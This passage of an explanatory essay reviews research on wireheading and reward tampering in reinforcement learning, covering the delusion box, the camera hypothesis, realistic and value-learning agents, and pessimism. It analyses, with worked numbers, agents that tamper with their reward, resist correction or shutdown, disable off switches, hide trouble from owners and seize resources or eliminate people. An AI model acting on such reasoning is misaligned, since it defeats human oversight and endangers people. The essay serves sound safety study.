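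Ring and Orseau describe only the knowledge-seeker, of their four agents, as behaving as designed, but they designed it to learn. It would have no particular reason to clean a floor, and might prefer a dirty one if dirt were more informative. The other three are vulnerable because they score their own observations, which the box controls. Removing the reward therefore isn't enough if the goal that replaces it still depends only on the camera picture.

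The reward maximiser keeps one advantage over the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents. It needs to forge only its reward, so it can still observe the world accurately, while the other two have to forge their observations. Ring and Orseau compare it with a human drug user who never loses the ability to reason. Accurate observations become useful to the reward maximiser once something can destroy it, but nothing can in this part of their paper.

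Ring and Orseau present these results as "statements" backed by "arguments", with proofs where they can give them. The algebra behind the reward maximiser's threshold is simple and hard to dispute. The assumption that the agent has explored enough to be confident about the box is less certain. An agent that earns a steady 0.9 from honest work may never try the box, and then it has no direct evidence that the box exists. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, take the incentive to tamper as given and look for a different kind of agent.

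### What the reward stands for

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, give a reason why a capable agent would look for a way to seize its reward signal. They consider an idealised agent that learns about its goal from its observations, and find that it can "never disambiguate the message from the referent". When people send a large reward because something in the world is satisfactory, the agent has to work out what satisfied them. It may conclude that the sending of the reward did, and no observation can refute that.

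Cohen explains the idea with a thought experiment in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea. A magic box, unrelated to the delusion box, accurately shows how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1, where 1 is as good as it could be. A camera points at the display, software reads the number, and the agent receives it as its reward. The designers have therefore solved the hard problem of measuring what they care about, and their reward function is perfect.

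The agent still has at least two explanations for its past rewards. The *display hypothesis* is that its reward equals the number on the magic box, and the *camera hypothesis* is that it equals the number the camera records. Cohen calls the first model distal (farther from the agent's own computation) and the second proximal (nearer to it). Both fit every reward the agent has received, as long as nothing has come between the camera and the display.

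The agent can test the display hypothesis against the camera hypothesis by writing a number on a piece of paper and holding it in front of the lens. Its reward is then the number on the paper, so the display hypothesis predicts the reward incorrectly. The camera hypothesis passes this test and would pass any other of this kind, because all the agent's reward comes through the camera.

One of the interviewers suggests teaching the agent that the paper isn't what the reward means, by holding up a sheet of paper during training and telling the agent that the resulting reward doesn't count. Cohen answers that this correction also has to reach the agent through some signal, such as a button. The agent can then adopt a slightly longer camera hypothesis, that reward is what the camera sees unless somebody presses the button. Each correction makes this hypothesis more complicated, and Cohen thinks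 it's worth investigating whether enough corrections could make the agent disregard it.

### When the test is worth its cost

The agent can have reason to test the camera hypothesis even if it thinks the hypothesis is unlikely. Suppose it keeps the display at 0.6 by doing its task and gives the camera hypothesis a probability of only 0.1. Testing the hypothesis means giving up all its reward for one step. If the hypothesis is right, the agent can collect 1 at every step from then on. Otherwise, it goes back to earning 0.6.

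With a discount factor of 0.99, honest work has a return of 60 and testing has an expected return of 0.99 × (0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 60), or about 63.4, so the agent runs the test. With a discount factor of 0.9, honest work has a return of 6 and testing 5.76, so the agent leaves the camera alone. Testing is the better choice when the discount factor is above about 0.94. A patient agent has many steps in which to use what it learns, so it will run tests that an impatient one would skip. The example also assumes that nobody comes to remove the paper, which matters a great deal.

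### The six assumptions

Cohen restates the argument's six assumptions in an essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. In slightly simplified wording they are:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about its unknown environment at least as well as a human does.
2. An advanced agent that plans under uncertainty is likely to understand the costs and benefits of learning, and to act rationally on that understanding.
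3. The agent is not likely to have a strong built-in bias towards the goal its designers want it to learn (the display) and against the physical signal (the camera).
4. Experiments that separate the two hypotheses cost little, whichever of them is true.
5. If we can't conceivably find a theoretical argument that rules an achievement out, it is probably possible for an agent with a rich enough set of actions.
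6. A sufficiently advanced agent is likely to beat a suboptimal one in a game, if winning is possible.

The first four support the conclusion that matters for wireheading, that the agent will run the test and then act on the camera hypothesis. The last two support a more alarming claim, that the agent could protect its signal from people who would take the paper away, and that those people would lose. One can accept the argument for tampering and still doubt the one for takeover, because the takeover argument depends on what an agent has to gain from defending itself.

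### Objections

Critics have mostly attacked the assumption about forming hypotheses. They argue that a trained system won't speculate about where its reward comes from, because training on reward doesn't make it try to get reward. The interviewers attribute this view to Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. Cohen replies with the example of an agent that faces one unfamiliar video game after another and gets 50 tries at each. To do well, it has to use its early tries to find out what raises the score and its later ones to raise it, which amounts to deliberately maximising reward. In a forum comment, Cohen argues more generally that an advanced agent would fail at some tasks if it didn't test several ideas about what leads to reinforcement.

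This is a good reply for the games, but it is less clear that an agent that treats the score as its goal in an unfamiliar game would do the same while cleaning a floor it knows well. Cohen argues in his essay that the agent would at least consider a strategy that had worked elsewhere, and would find that it works for cleaning too. That is a prediction about how training turns out, so argument alone can't settle it. The dispute doesn't apply to an ideal reward maximiser like AIXI, which by definition chooses its actions by expected reward, but whether real trained systems resemble AIXI is an empirical question.

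The critics also point out that people don't spend their lives maximising dopamine. Cohen responds that people aren't pure reinforcement learners, since they have inborn drives, such as sexual attraction, that they didn't learn from reward. But his critics allow for inborn reward circuits in the brain, so this reply is weaker than he makes it sound. The interviewers similarly note that evolution selected humans for reproductive success, yet few people aim at it. Cohen answers that evolution is slow and works only through lives actually lived, whereas a learning algorithm can also train on imagined situations and will weed out such failures much faster.

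I think the assumption about bias is the argument's most interesting weak point, and Cohen supplies the counterexample. A program that has only ever seen chessboards can explain its rewards by supposing that the world is a chessboard and that winning pays. The rival explanation has to include a planet, a computer on it that simulates chess, and a memory cell that records the result. If the rival takes 100 extra bits to describe, AIXI's weighting starts it with less than a trillionth of the other's weight, and it would never be worth losing a game to test it. An agent that works in the real world has to model cameras and computers anyway, so the extra description is short. Cohen puts a 25% chance on this assumption failing for at least 35% of very advanced agents whose builders take no care to avoid the danger, and says that he has tilted his odds towards optimism.

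Cohen gives a higher figure, 40%, for the chance that the assumption about rational learning fails for at least 40% of such agents. He has designed a pessimistic agent for which it fails, because the agent expects the worst of actions it hasn't tried. The assumption can also fail by accident, if developers keep an agent's behaviour close to that of the humans it learned from. Another objection from the interview is that some agents learn the wrong goal. For example, an agent that always found a star at the right-hand edge of the screen in training goes right even when the star is on the left. Cohen regards this as a failure to consider enough hypotheses, and expects it to limit how capable such an agent can become.

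The assumption that an agent loses little by experimenting fails if the agent cares only about the next few rewards, as in the calculation with a discount factor of 0.9. It also implicitly assumes that the experiment is possible, as Cohen concedes in an appendix to the essay. Suppose an agent knows it will never see another reward, and maximises the reward it would receive if the rewards continued. It would learn nothing from holding paper in front of the camera, because it could no longer see how this affected its reward.

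Such an agent never becomes certain whether the camera hypothesis is true, so its best plan is to maximise the average of its rewards under the two hypotheses, weighted by their probabilities. Rewards can't exceed 1 under either hypothesis, so neither can dominate the average, and a capable enough agent could nearly satisfy both. It would put a sheet of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera and devote vast resources both to guarding the paper and to improving the world.

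## Which agents would decline to wirehead, and why?

Most proposals for agents that decline to wirehead have the agent evaluate its plans with a function that those plans can't alter. Such an agent may judge that seizing the reward signal would work against its goals, whereas the same act is a good plan for an agent that only wants to receive a large reward. The proposals differ in which function they use and what it measures.

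In an early argument, *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) expected self-improving systems to express their goals as a utility function, a rule that scores each outcome by how desirable it is. Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), a talk on the paper, illustrates the need for a utility function with a program that can play chess or checkers and has to weigh one against the other. Omohundro argued that almost all self-improving systems would protect their utility function from modification and their measurements of utility from corruption. He called the false success that comes from corrupted measurements counterfeit utility. A chess program that counterfeits its wins will win fewer real games, so a program whose goal is to win has a reason to prevent this. He allowed that some exceptional systems would want to change their utility functions.

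Tomasik (2014), in an essay on wireheading in animals and machines, suggests that whether an agent would wirehead depends, crudely, on whether it applies its utility function to an act before or after taking it. Suppose an agent could rewrite its source code so that it always reports the maximum reward. If the agent evaluates the rewrite afterwards, it uses the new code, which gives the highest possible score. If it evaluates the rewrite beforehand, it uses the original code, which predicts that the agent will stop working on the outside world and so gives a very low score.

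Tomasik adds that an agent of the second kind should take care not to wirehead by accident. To get smarter, it eventually has to modify itself, including its beliefs and utility function, but it can check every proposed change with the unmodified versions. He isn't sure that this works, and he has heard of real AI systems that wireheaded themselves. Evaluating an act in advance also doesn't improve a bad goal. A light-seeking robot can satisfy its goal by pressing itself against a bulb forever, without modifying itself.

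### Three ways to value a rewrite

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) models this mathematically. At each step, the agent chooses an ordinary action and the utility function it will have at the next step, which can be the one it already has. Changing the utility function carries no penalty in itself, and the agent can make any change at any time. This is a deliberate overstatement of what a real system could do.

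The agent values an action at step $t$ by a discounted sum of expected utilities,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma^{k-t}\,u(h_k)\right]$$

where $h_k$ is everything that has happened up to and including step $k$, leaving out the rewrites themselves. The formula doesn't specify which utility function $u$ is, or who will be choosing the later actions. Everitt and colleagues define three kinds of agent by how they fill these gaps:

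- A *hedonistic* agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have by then.
- An *ignorant* agent scores every future step with its current utility function, and assumes that it will keep following its current policy whatever it does to itself.
- A *realistic* agent also scores every future step with its current utility function, but predicts that its later actions will come from whatever policy it has by then.

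Their example is a program that plays chess through a text interface and discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function. If it submits a certain command, the new function returns 1 for everything, so every position counts as a win. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that each game is one step, with a utility of 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, and that γ is 0.9. Suppose also that the program wins 60% of its games with its original utility function, but only 5% after the rewrite, because it then has no reason to prefer one move to another. It can submit the command while still playing the current game properly, so its play gets worse only from the next game.

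| Agent | Value of leaving the function alone | Value of the rewrite | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Rewrites |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | 6 | 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1.05 | Declines |

The hedonistic agent gets 10 because the new function gives every game a 1, including the current one. Everitt and colleagues prove that no policy can beat this rewrite by the hedonistic standard. The result also holds for a version of the agent that correctly predicts that the rewrite will make it terrible at chess. That version still makes the change, so foresight alone doesn't prevent wireheading.

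The ignorant agent uses the right function but makes a bad prediction. It expects to go on playing good chess after the rewrite, so it is indifferent to the rewrite. This kind of agent is at risk of damaging itself. One of the paper's examples of self-modification is a Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its own computer. An ignorant rover would not consider the loss of its own judgement when choosing what to do. Designers who assume that an agent's actions can affect only the outside world will typically build this kind of agent.

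The realistic agent declines to wirehead because it judges the future by its current utility function and predicts that wireheading would make it act worse by that function. Everitt and colleagues concede that its good performance is "nearly tautological", since they measure performance by the original utility function and the agent maximises exactly that. Their less obvious main theorem shows that if the agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later switches to will also choose optimal actions by the original function in every situation it reaches. The agent can still make harmless changes, such as speeding up its own code, and the designer doesn't have to write a penalty for self-modification into the utility function. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard had earlier proved only that at least one optimal policy does not modify itself. That is also true of the ignorant agent,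 so it offers little protection.

The theorem doesn't cover tampering with the *input* to the utility function. Suppose the chess program's original function is "the reward I just received", as is usual in reinforcement learning. A realistic program won't replace this function. But if it can make the interface send a reward of 1 after every game, that plan scores the full 10 under its original function, so the program carries it out. Everitt and colleagues use the word wireheading only for tampering with the input, and treat changes to the utility function as a separate kind of tampering.

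Everitt, Hutter, Kumar and Krakovna later brought the same idea closer to ordinary reinforcement learning in *Reward tampering problems and solutions in reinforcement learning* (2021). They call it current-reward-function optimisation. The agent predicts what would follow from each plan, scores the predictions with its current reward function, and picks the plan with the highest total. The cleaning robot whose reward function returns 1 for a picture without dirt would therefore not rewrite that function, because it predicts a week of pictures showing dirt and its current function scores them 0. But putting tape over its lens would still score well, because the robot predicts a week of pictures without dirt and scores each one 1. To reject that plan, it needs a goal that isn't about pictures.

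### A goal in the world model

In 2012 Hibbard proposed *model-based utility functions*. The agent uses its observations to build a model of the world, and its utility function scores the modeled world rather than the observations. A robot with this design uses its camera only to learn about the floor, so it gains nothing by taping over the lens.

In the one-page note *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) defends the idea by introspection. He writes that he avoids becoming a methamphetamine addict because his model of the world predicts that addiction would change his motives. He would stop valuing his health and his relations with his wife, which he values now. This is the realistic agent's reasoning applied to a drug, but it also adds to that agent's design, because Hibbard's goals concern his actual health and marriage rather than the feeling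 that they are fine.

Everitt and Hutter give a short proof of why this works. They split the state of the world into two parts. One is the *inner state* $\check{s}$, which covers the floor, the chessboard and everything else that matters. The other, $d$, is whatever the agent has done to its reward signal, for example fixing it at 1. If the utility function depends only on the inner state, the value of an action $a$ is

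$$V(a) = \sum_{\check{s}} B(\check{s}\mid a)\,u(\check{s})$$

where $B(\check{s}\mid a)$ is the agent's probability that the action leads to that inner state. The tampering $d$ has dropped out of the formula, so the agent gains nothing by it. If tampering can change the utility only by some small amount ε, the agent's valuation of any action shifts by at most ε, so the temptation stays small too.

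A function of the world's state can depend on more than the inner state, because the agent's sensors are also part of the world. Everitt and Hutter's counterexample is a utility agent whose function scores the world by its reward sensor's reading. This is formally a utility function over states, but they write that the agent "strongly endorses self-delusion". Suppose the cleaning robot expects a clean floor 60% of the time if it cleans and 10% of the time if it tapes over its lens.

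| What the utility function scores | Clean | Tape over the lens |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the floor is clean | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Whether the camera reports a clean floor | 0.6 | 1 |

Both rows describe utility agents, and only one of them cleans.

Hibbard accepts that his agent needs an accurate model of its environment, but argues that an agent with an inaccurate one will have much simpler problems than wireheading, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer and shooting itself in the head. That is true of gross errors, but small ones are more worrying, because an agent that searches through thousands of plans for the highest score will tend to find those its model overrates. For example, a robot whose model doesn't distinguish a clean floor from a floor under a clean rug might buy rugs to cover the dirt. Its designer would be no better off, even though the robot hasn't tampered with its sensors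 or its utility function.

The function is also hard to write down. A designer has to find what represents the floor in the agent's model, and if the model is a neural network, nobody may know which of its internal numbers represent dirt. For a goal like making people happy, it is hard to say what to look for even in a readable model. Tomasik similarly argues that telling human beings apart from inanimate matter takes a good deal of common sense, which somebody has to program or teach. Reward has a great advantage here because a person can send it without being able to define what they are rewarding.

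### Reward as evidence

Everitt and Hutter try to keep that advantage in a design they call *value reinforcement learning*. The agent assumes there is a true utility function it doesn't know, and treats each reward as evidence about it. If a chess judge sends 1 after a certain position, the agent concludes that the true function gives that position a 1. It then tries to reach positions it believes have high utility.

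On its own this doesn't help. Everitt and Hutter prove that without a further constraint, such an agent values every action exactly as an ordinary reward maximiser does. In their example, a chess agent can bring about a neutral position or lose the game, and it can also fix its reward sensor at 1. It thinks there is a 2/3 chance that the true utility function is $u_1$, which scores a loss as −1, and a 1/3 chance that it is $u_2$, which scores a loss as +1. Both score the neutral position as 0. If the agent loses with the sensor fixed, it will see a reward of 1 in a lost position, which is consistent only with $u_2$. It will then be certain that losing was good, so it values this plan at 1 and loses on purpose to create evidence for the goal that is easiest to satisfy.

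The remedy is a constraint on which actions the agent may consider. The agent has two ways of predicting its reward in a state $s$:

- $B(r\mid s)$ is the probability that it will *observe* reward $r$, given everything it knows about the world, including its own sensors.
- $C(r\mid s)$ is the probability that the *true utility* of the state is $r$, given its current beliefs about the utility function.

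As long as the signal is intact, the agent's probability of observing reward $r$ in state $s$, $B(r\mid s)$, equals its probability that $s$ is worth $r$, $C(r\mid s)$. The agent may take an action only if the two are equal for every reward in every state the action might lead to. In the chess example, losing with the sensor fixed at 1 fails this test, because the agent is certain to observe a 1 but gives only a 1/3 probability to a loss being worth 1. Losing with an intact sensor has an expected value of (2/3 × −1) + (1/3 × 1) = −1/3. The neutral position is worth 0, so the agent stays there.

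With the constraint in place, the value of an action becomes

$$V(a)=\sum_{s,u}B(s\mid a)\,C(u)\,u(s)$$

where $C(u)$ is the probability that $u$ is the true utility function. The observed reward has disappeared from the formula. The agent still learns from rewards when they arrive, but it can't plan to receive misleading ones. Everitt and Hutter compare this with looking in a fridge for milk. Seeing milk should change your mind about whether there is any, but your decision to look shouldn't, and you certainly shouldn't hold a picture of milk in front of your eyes. The designer also doesn't have to list the actions that count as wireheading, because the test uses only the agent's own probabilities.

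They tested this in a small simulation with 20 states, each pairing one of five inner states with one of four reward sensor conditions: accurate, reversed, stuck at the minimum of −3, or stuck at the maximum of 3. The agent didn't know which of ten utility functions was true. An ordinary reward maximiser always chose a state with the sensor stuck at 3. The constrained agent calculated its probabilities for the ten functions from two states that the experimenters had designated as having an accurate sensor, and under most settings every action it was allowed to take kept the sensor accurate.

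This result is encouraging, but it covers only an agent that takes one action and receives one reward. Extending it to a sequence is an open problem. Someone also has to supply the list of possible utility functions and identify a few states in which the sensor is known to be accurate. Everitt and Hutter warn that wireheading may return if the list includes "utility is whatever the sensor reports", which is another form of Cohen's camera hypothesis. They hope that such functions will start with too little probability to affect the agent's choices, but Cohen's later argument gives some reason to doubt this for an agent that already has to model cameras and computers.

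### Expecting the worst

Another approach leaves the agent unsure what its reward refers to and makes it cautious about finding out. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an ideal agent that ranks its models of the world by probability and keeps the most likely ones until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β, say 95%. It then picks the policy with the highest return in the worst of those models. Since such an agent would hardly ever try anything new, it can let a mentor, such as a human operator, make a decision instead. It does this more often when it thinks the mentor might get a much higher return than its own worst case.

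The patient agent that earned 0.6 per step found the test with the sheet of paper worth running, even though it gave the camera hypothesis a probability of only 0.1. A pessimistic agent in the same position considers only the worse case, in which the display hypothesis is right and the test wastes one step. With γ = 0.99, it values the test at 0.99 × 60 = 59.4 and honest work at 60, so it keeps working.

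This protection depends on β. If the agent assigned 97% to the camera hypothesis and 3% to the display hypothesis, a 95% pessimist would drop the display hypothesis and reach for the paper, while a 99% pessimist would keep both hypotheses. Cohen and Hutter present their version of the argument in an informal appendix and say they don't claim to have settled the matter.

Their formal result is more general. Let $E$ be any event that has never happened, such as a particular catastrophe. The probability that the agent never causes $E$ for the first time on its own initiative is at least

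$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}$$

where $w(\mu)$ is the weight the agent initially gives to the true model of the world. The proof uses a second model, identical to the true one until $E$ happens, after which all rewards are 0 forever. Nothing the agent has seen can refute this model while $E$ has never happened, and $c_E$ is its weight relative to the true one. A pessimist that still takes it seriously will avoid $E$ or ask the mentor. The designers need not recognise $E$ or know how to describe it, as long as the agent's models are rich enough to detect it. A first act of tampering would seem to qualify.

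The guarantee can require extreme pessimism. If the true model starts with a weight of 0.01 and $c_E$ is 0.001, a 99% guarantee needs a β of 0.9999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest first letting the mentor act alone for a long time, which would raise the true model's weight. They prove that the agent will eventually do at least as well as its mentor while asking for help less and less. In their toy case, the mentor flips a fair coin and heads gives twice as much reward as tails. The agent does better than the mentor by learning to favour heads. There are only informal arguments about whether a very pessimistic agent would outperform a person at anything complicated. The agent also inherits its mentor's faults, because the guarantee doesn't cover anything the mentor does. In a rich environment nobody could compute the agent's choices, so any real system would be an approximation that the proof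 doesn't cover.

### What a stable judge costs

An agent that protects its utility function from its own tampering has the same reason to protect it from its designers. If the designers made a mistake in the function and want to correct it, Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent will resist, because the correction is a loss according to its current function. If it learns its goals by updating its utility function, it will want to turn itself into an agent that no longer learns. If its designers make it explore at random occasionally, it may remove that behavior, since exploring usually lowers expected utility. Value reinforcement learning avoids the conflict over learning by fixing the goal as the unknown true function from the start, so new evidence changes the agent's beliefs but not its goal.

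A designer could instead have the agent plan as though its reward function will never change, as the ignorant agent does. The agent then has no reason to resist a correction, but it also has no reason to protect its reward function from accidents. Herd, Read and O'Reilly concluded in 2018 that such trade-offs are general, and that each mitigation they considered made some other risk worse.

All these proofs also treat the agent as a single decision-maker, while a real system would have parts. In a planner, for example, one part might propose plans, a second predict their results, a third assign them values and a fourth choose among them. If developers trained the fourth part to obtain high values over the long run, and it became very good at this, it might choose plans that alter the third part, even though the system's utility function is about the state of the world. Developers don't need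 to train it that way, however. If it learns only to pick the best of the plans currently available, it won't choose a plan in order to raise the values of later ones. The danger therefore seems avoidable, but a designer has to check how each part was trained as well as the whole system's utility function.

Yampolskiy concluded in 2014 that wireheading remained unsolved for rational self-improving systems above a certain level of capability, despite the common opinion that such machines would choose not to do it. The realistic agent is the most direct answer to him, but its proof assumes that the agent knows exactly what each change to itself will do. Everitt and colleagues call relaxing that assumption an important next step. A system redesigning itself to become more intelligent than it has ever been is probably the least able to predict the effects of its changes.

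## Does a wireheading agent have reason to defend itself?

An agent that has fixed its reward at the maximum can still lose that reward if somebody switches it off, repairs the sensor or overwrites its program. If the agent knows about these threats, its best response depends on how much future reward they put at risk and how hard they are to prevent. Some people conclude that a wireheading machine would be harmless because it would have nothing left to do, while others conclude that it would seize everything it could to protect itself.

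### When the world can overwrite the agent

In the first half of Ring and Orseau's paper, nothing can destroy the agent, so it risks nothing by using the delusion box. In the second half, the agent's program is part of the environment, which can read and rewrite it. At each step the agent outputs an ordinary action, a program for the box, and the code it wants to run as its own program next. The environment returns an observation and the program that will run, which may differ from the one the agent requested. The agent can therefore die, meaning that another program replaces it.

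Ring and Orseau compare the reward maximiser with a *survival agent*, whose utility is 1 at every step at which its program matches the original, and 0 otherwise. They argue that with a delusion box, the optimal reward maximiser behaves exactly like the optimal survival agent. While its original program is running, the reward maximiser sets the box to return the maximum reward of 1. Once another program has taken over, the reward is 0. The reward therefore always equals the survival agent's utility, and because both agents weight the future in the same way, the same actions are best for both.

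The argument assumes several special conditions:

- The only possible replacement is a "simpleton" program that always takes the same action and sets the box to return 0.
- The box can change the reward without hiding anything else, so the agent still sees the world accurately, including the reward it would have earned honestly.
- The agent already knows the true environment and has nothing to learn.
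- The environment can't interfere with the program in the box. It can only attack the agent's own program.

Most of the argument depends on the case of the simpleton, a program that does nothing except keep the box set to 1. Suppose an engineer could replace the agent's program with this one. A survival agent would resist because it would lose its original program. A reward maximiser would have no reason to object, because it would predict the same stream of 1s either way. It protects its program only when losing it would mean losing the reward. The argument also depends on the assumption about the box, since a real agent would have to guard its camera and wiring as well as its code.

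Ring and Orseau present this as a special case with a more general meaning. They think it reasonable to assume that a learning agent would behave similarly and become identical to the survival agent in the limit, but they don't prove it.

Almost any agent with a long-term goal has some reason to survive. A knowledge-seeking agent, for example, needs its program intact to keep choosing informative actions. But it isn't equivalent to a survival agent, because staying intact won't teach it anything. A reward maximiser with a working delusion box only has to stay intact to keep its reward high.

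### What protection is worth

A simple model, made up for illustration, shows how much an agent might give up for safety. The agent receives a reward of 1 at every step. After each step there is a probability $h$, the *hazard rate*, that something destroys the agent or cuts it off from its reward for good. Its expected return $V$ is the reward it gets now, plus the discounted value of being in the same position at the next step if it survives:

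$$V = 1 + \gamma(1-h)V, \quad\text{so}\quad V=\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-h)}$$

Now suppose the agent can spend $k$ steps building a shelter that cuts the hazard to $h'$. It gets no reward during the work and faces the old hazard throughout. Its expected return from building is

$$\frac{[\gamma(1-h)]^k}{1-\gamma(1-h')}$$

The project is worth starting if this exceeds $V$, which is the case when

$$k < \frac{\ln\left[\dfrac{1-\gamma(1-h)}{1-\gamma(1-h')}\right]}{-\ln[\gamma(1-h)]}$$

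The table uses a hazard of 0.01 per step, which the shelter reduces to 0.001. The last column replaces the shelter with a gamble in which the agent can try to disable its off switch immediately. This also cuts the hazard to 0.001 if it works, but destroys the agent if it fails.

| Discount factor | Return without protection | Return from a 100-step shelter | Most unrewarded steps worth paying | Highest risk of destruction worth taking |
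|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 16.8 | 0.04 | 2 | 14% |
| 0.99 | 50.3 | 12.2 | 29 | 45% |
| 0.999 | 91.0 | 165.7 | 154 | 82% |

The most patient agent gains a great deal from building the 100-step shelter, while the least patient one would lose almost everything. The most patient agent would even accept an 82% chance of immediate destruction for a safer future, which follows from maximising expected return. As the discount factor approaches 1, the longest shelter project worth starting approaches 229 steps, because the agent might not survive to finish a longer one.

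However, a wireheading agent may not have to give up any reward while it works. If it has glued a photograph over its camera or set a box to return 1, the reward keeps coming while it builds the shelter. Ring and Orseau's reward maximiser is in this position, because it can program the box and act on the world in the same step. Any reduction in hazard is then a gain unless the work adds new danger. Even the agent with a discount factor of 0.95 would prefer a return of 19.6 to 16.8, so impatience makes an agent passive only when protecting itself means giving up reward.

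The exception is an agent with a discount factor of zero. Its return is 1 regardless of the hazard, because only its next reward counts toward its return. Cohen and colleagues discuss this short-sightedness, called myopia, as a possible way to prevent an agent from seizing its reward, though they have concerns about it.

### The harmless wirehead

Yampolskiy reports a view that a system able to understand and change itself would produce counterfeit utility and lose its drive to do anything useful, so nobody would have a reason to pay for building one. The post *Artificial intelligence wireheading* similarly asks why a superintelligent agent wouldn't just increase its own reward number, and suggests that it would "brick" itself, meaning it would stop responding to commands and lose interest in everything else.

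The best-known version is a joke by the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach. His "Lebowski theorem", named after the idle hero of the film *The Big Lebowski*, is that no superintelligent AI will "bother with a task that is harder than hacking its reward function". *The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence* contrasts it with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's imagined machine that turns the Earth, and then parts of space, into paperclip factories. On Bach's view, such a machine would find it easier to stop wanting paperclips. The same page quotes a precursor from Stanisław Lem's 1971 novel *The Futurological Congress*, in which a clever enough machine works out whether it is easier to do its task or to get out of it.

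*The Lebowski Theorem*, an essay that tries to state the argument charitably, says that an AI capable of killing everyone for the sake of paperclips would have easier options, such as bribing a human to change its source code, copying itself with an easier reward function, or using gamma rays to set its utility counter to the maximum. If so, such a system would most likely go wrong by wireheading harmlessly.

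This is a reasonable argument about how a reward maximiser would *get* its reward, but not about what it would do next. Keeping the reward for a million steps may be much harder than getting it for one. The argument also doesn't apply to an agent that values paperclips rather than reward, which would predict that the hack leads to fewer paperclips. And a reward maximiser has no reason to prefer the easier task unless effort reduces its reward or raises its chance of losing it.

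Yampolskiy gives a real example of a program that became inert. Eurisko, which Douglas Lenat developed in the late 1970s, could change its own heuristics and goals. Lenat would leave it running overnight and often find it "dead" in the morning. It had changed its rules so that making no errors counted as much as making productive discoveries, and then met its new goal by doing nothing for the rest of the night.

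Eurisko had no reason to stay active because a program that does nothing makes no errors. A more capable agent could likewise become indifferent between surviving and being switched off if it rewrote its reward function to give every outcome the maximum, including outcomes in which it no longer exists, and then planned with the new function. The same would happen if it could set its reward to infinity, because one step of infinite reward would be worth as much as a million steps. But an agent that has only fixed its incoming reward signal at 1 has a reason to keep going, because it still needs the signal to arrive.

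### The fortress

The opposite view is that the agent would treat people as a hazard. Yampolskiy, citing the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes a system that subdues or kills everyone to remove anything that might reduce its reward. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group summary of part of Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, describes "infrastructure profusion", in which an AI redirects most resources to infrastructure for its goal, at humanity's expense. Cohen and Hutter cite Bostrom and Omohundro for their suggestion that stable wireheading could plausibly require control over all existing infrastructure.

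Cohen, Hutter and Osborne develop this into an argument about resources in their 2022 paper. Their article for general readers in The Conversation, *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, returns to the agent that has learned to maximise the number its camera sees. Once the camera sees a 1, the agent tries to increase the chance that the camera will see a 1 forever. Asteroids, cosmic rays or meddling humans might damage the camera, and the agent can always use more energy to reduce that risk a little further. It would therefore compete with people for all the usable energy on Earth, and if it won, people would have none left to live on.

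The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* describes an agent that has glued a photograph over its camera and can still plan well enough to eliminate anyone who might remove the photograph. The agent would also use an extraordinary amount of energy to guard against the remote chance of a comet striking its sensors.

Whether this is right depends partly on how much reward the agent must give up to use the energy for defence. In the model above, suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.999 has already cut its hazard to one in a million per step. Its return is about 999, compared with 1,000 if it were perfectly safe. Removing the remaining hazard wouldn't make up for even one step without reward, so this agent wouldn't defend itself against the comet if doing so meant losing that much. Cohen and colleagues' conclusion is much more plausible if the reward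 continues during the work, because a strict maximiser would then pursue any gain in safety, however small.

Patience also matters when the agent hasn't tampered with anything. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) finds that agents that maximise their long-run average reward would generally stop people from deactivating them if they physically could. It only speculates that agents with a discount factor close to 1 would also tend to seek large amounts of power and resources. A wireheading agent with bounded reward wouldn't need those resources to get more reward per step, so it would want them mainly for protection.

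If the reward is unbounded, the agent has another use for resources. Yampolskiy describes a machine that converts the matter of the universe into memory to store an ever larger number. Each extra bit roughly doubles the largest number it can store. With a discount factor of 0.99, doubling an endless reward is worth going about 69 steps without any. Even at 0.95, it is worth about 13. Impatience is much weaker protection here because the agent can always pursue another doubling.

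The agent also has to be able to beat people in a contest for resources, as Cohen and colleagues assume it can. For a weaker agent, attacking its operators could be the most dangerous option. In the table, the agent with a discount factor of 0.99 should leave its off switch alone if it thinks tampering with the switch has more than a 45% chance of getting the agent destroyed.

Ring and Orseau suggest that their goal-seeking agent could find a safe state by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, and a reward maximiser has the same options. A robot that has taped over its camera and stopped cleaning gives its owner a good reason to repair it. If its reward no longer depends on what it does, it can keep cleaning without losing any reward, and this may be the easiest way to protect itself. Its owner would then see a clean floor and no sign of trouble. The robot would keep cleaning only until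 it found a safer option, which for a very capable robot might be removing the owner.

Yampolskiy also considers whether competition would weed out wireheading machines, because they would stagnate while others improved. He thinks this is likely for machines up to about human level, but less likely for superintelligent ones, which might have no competitors. Even for machines up to human level, the prediction depends on wireheading machines making no effort to improve. A wireheading agent that knows a competitor threatens its reward has a reason to improve itself too.

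### When death scores zero

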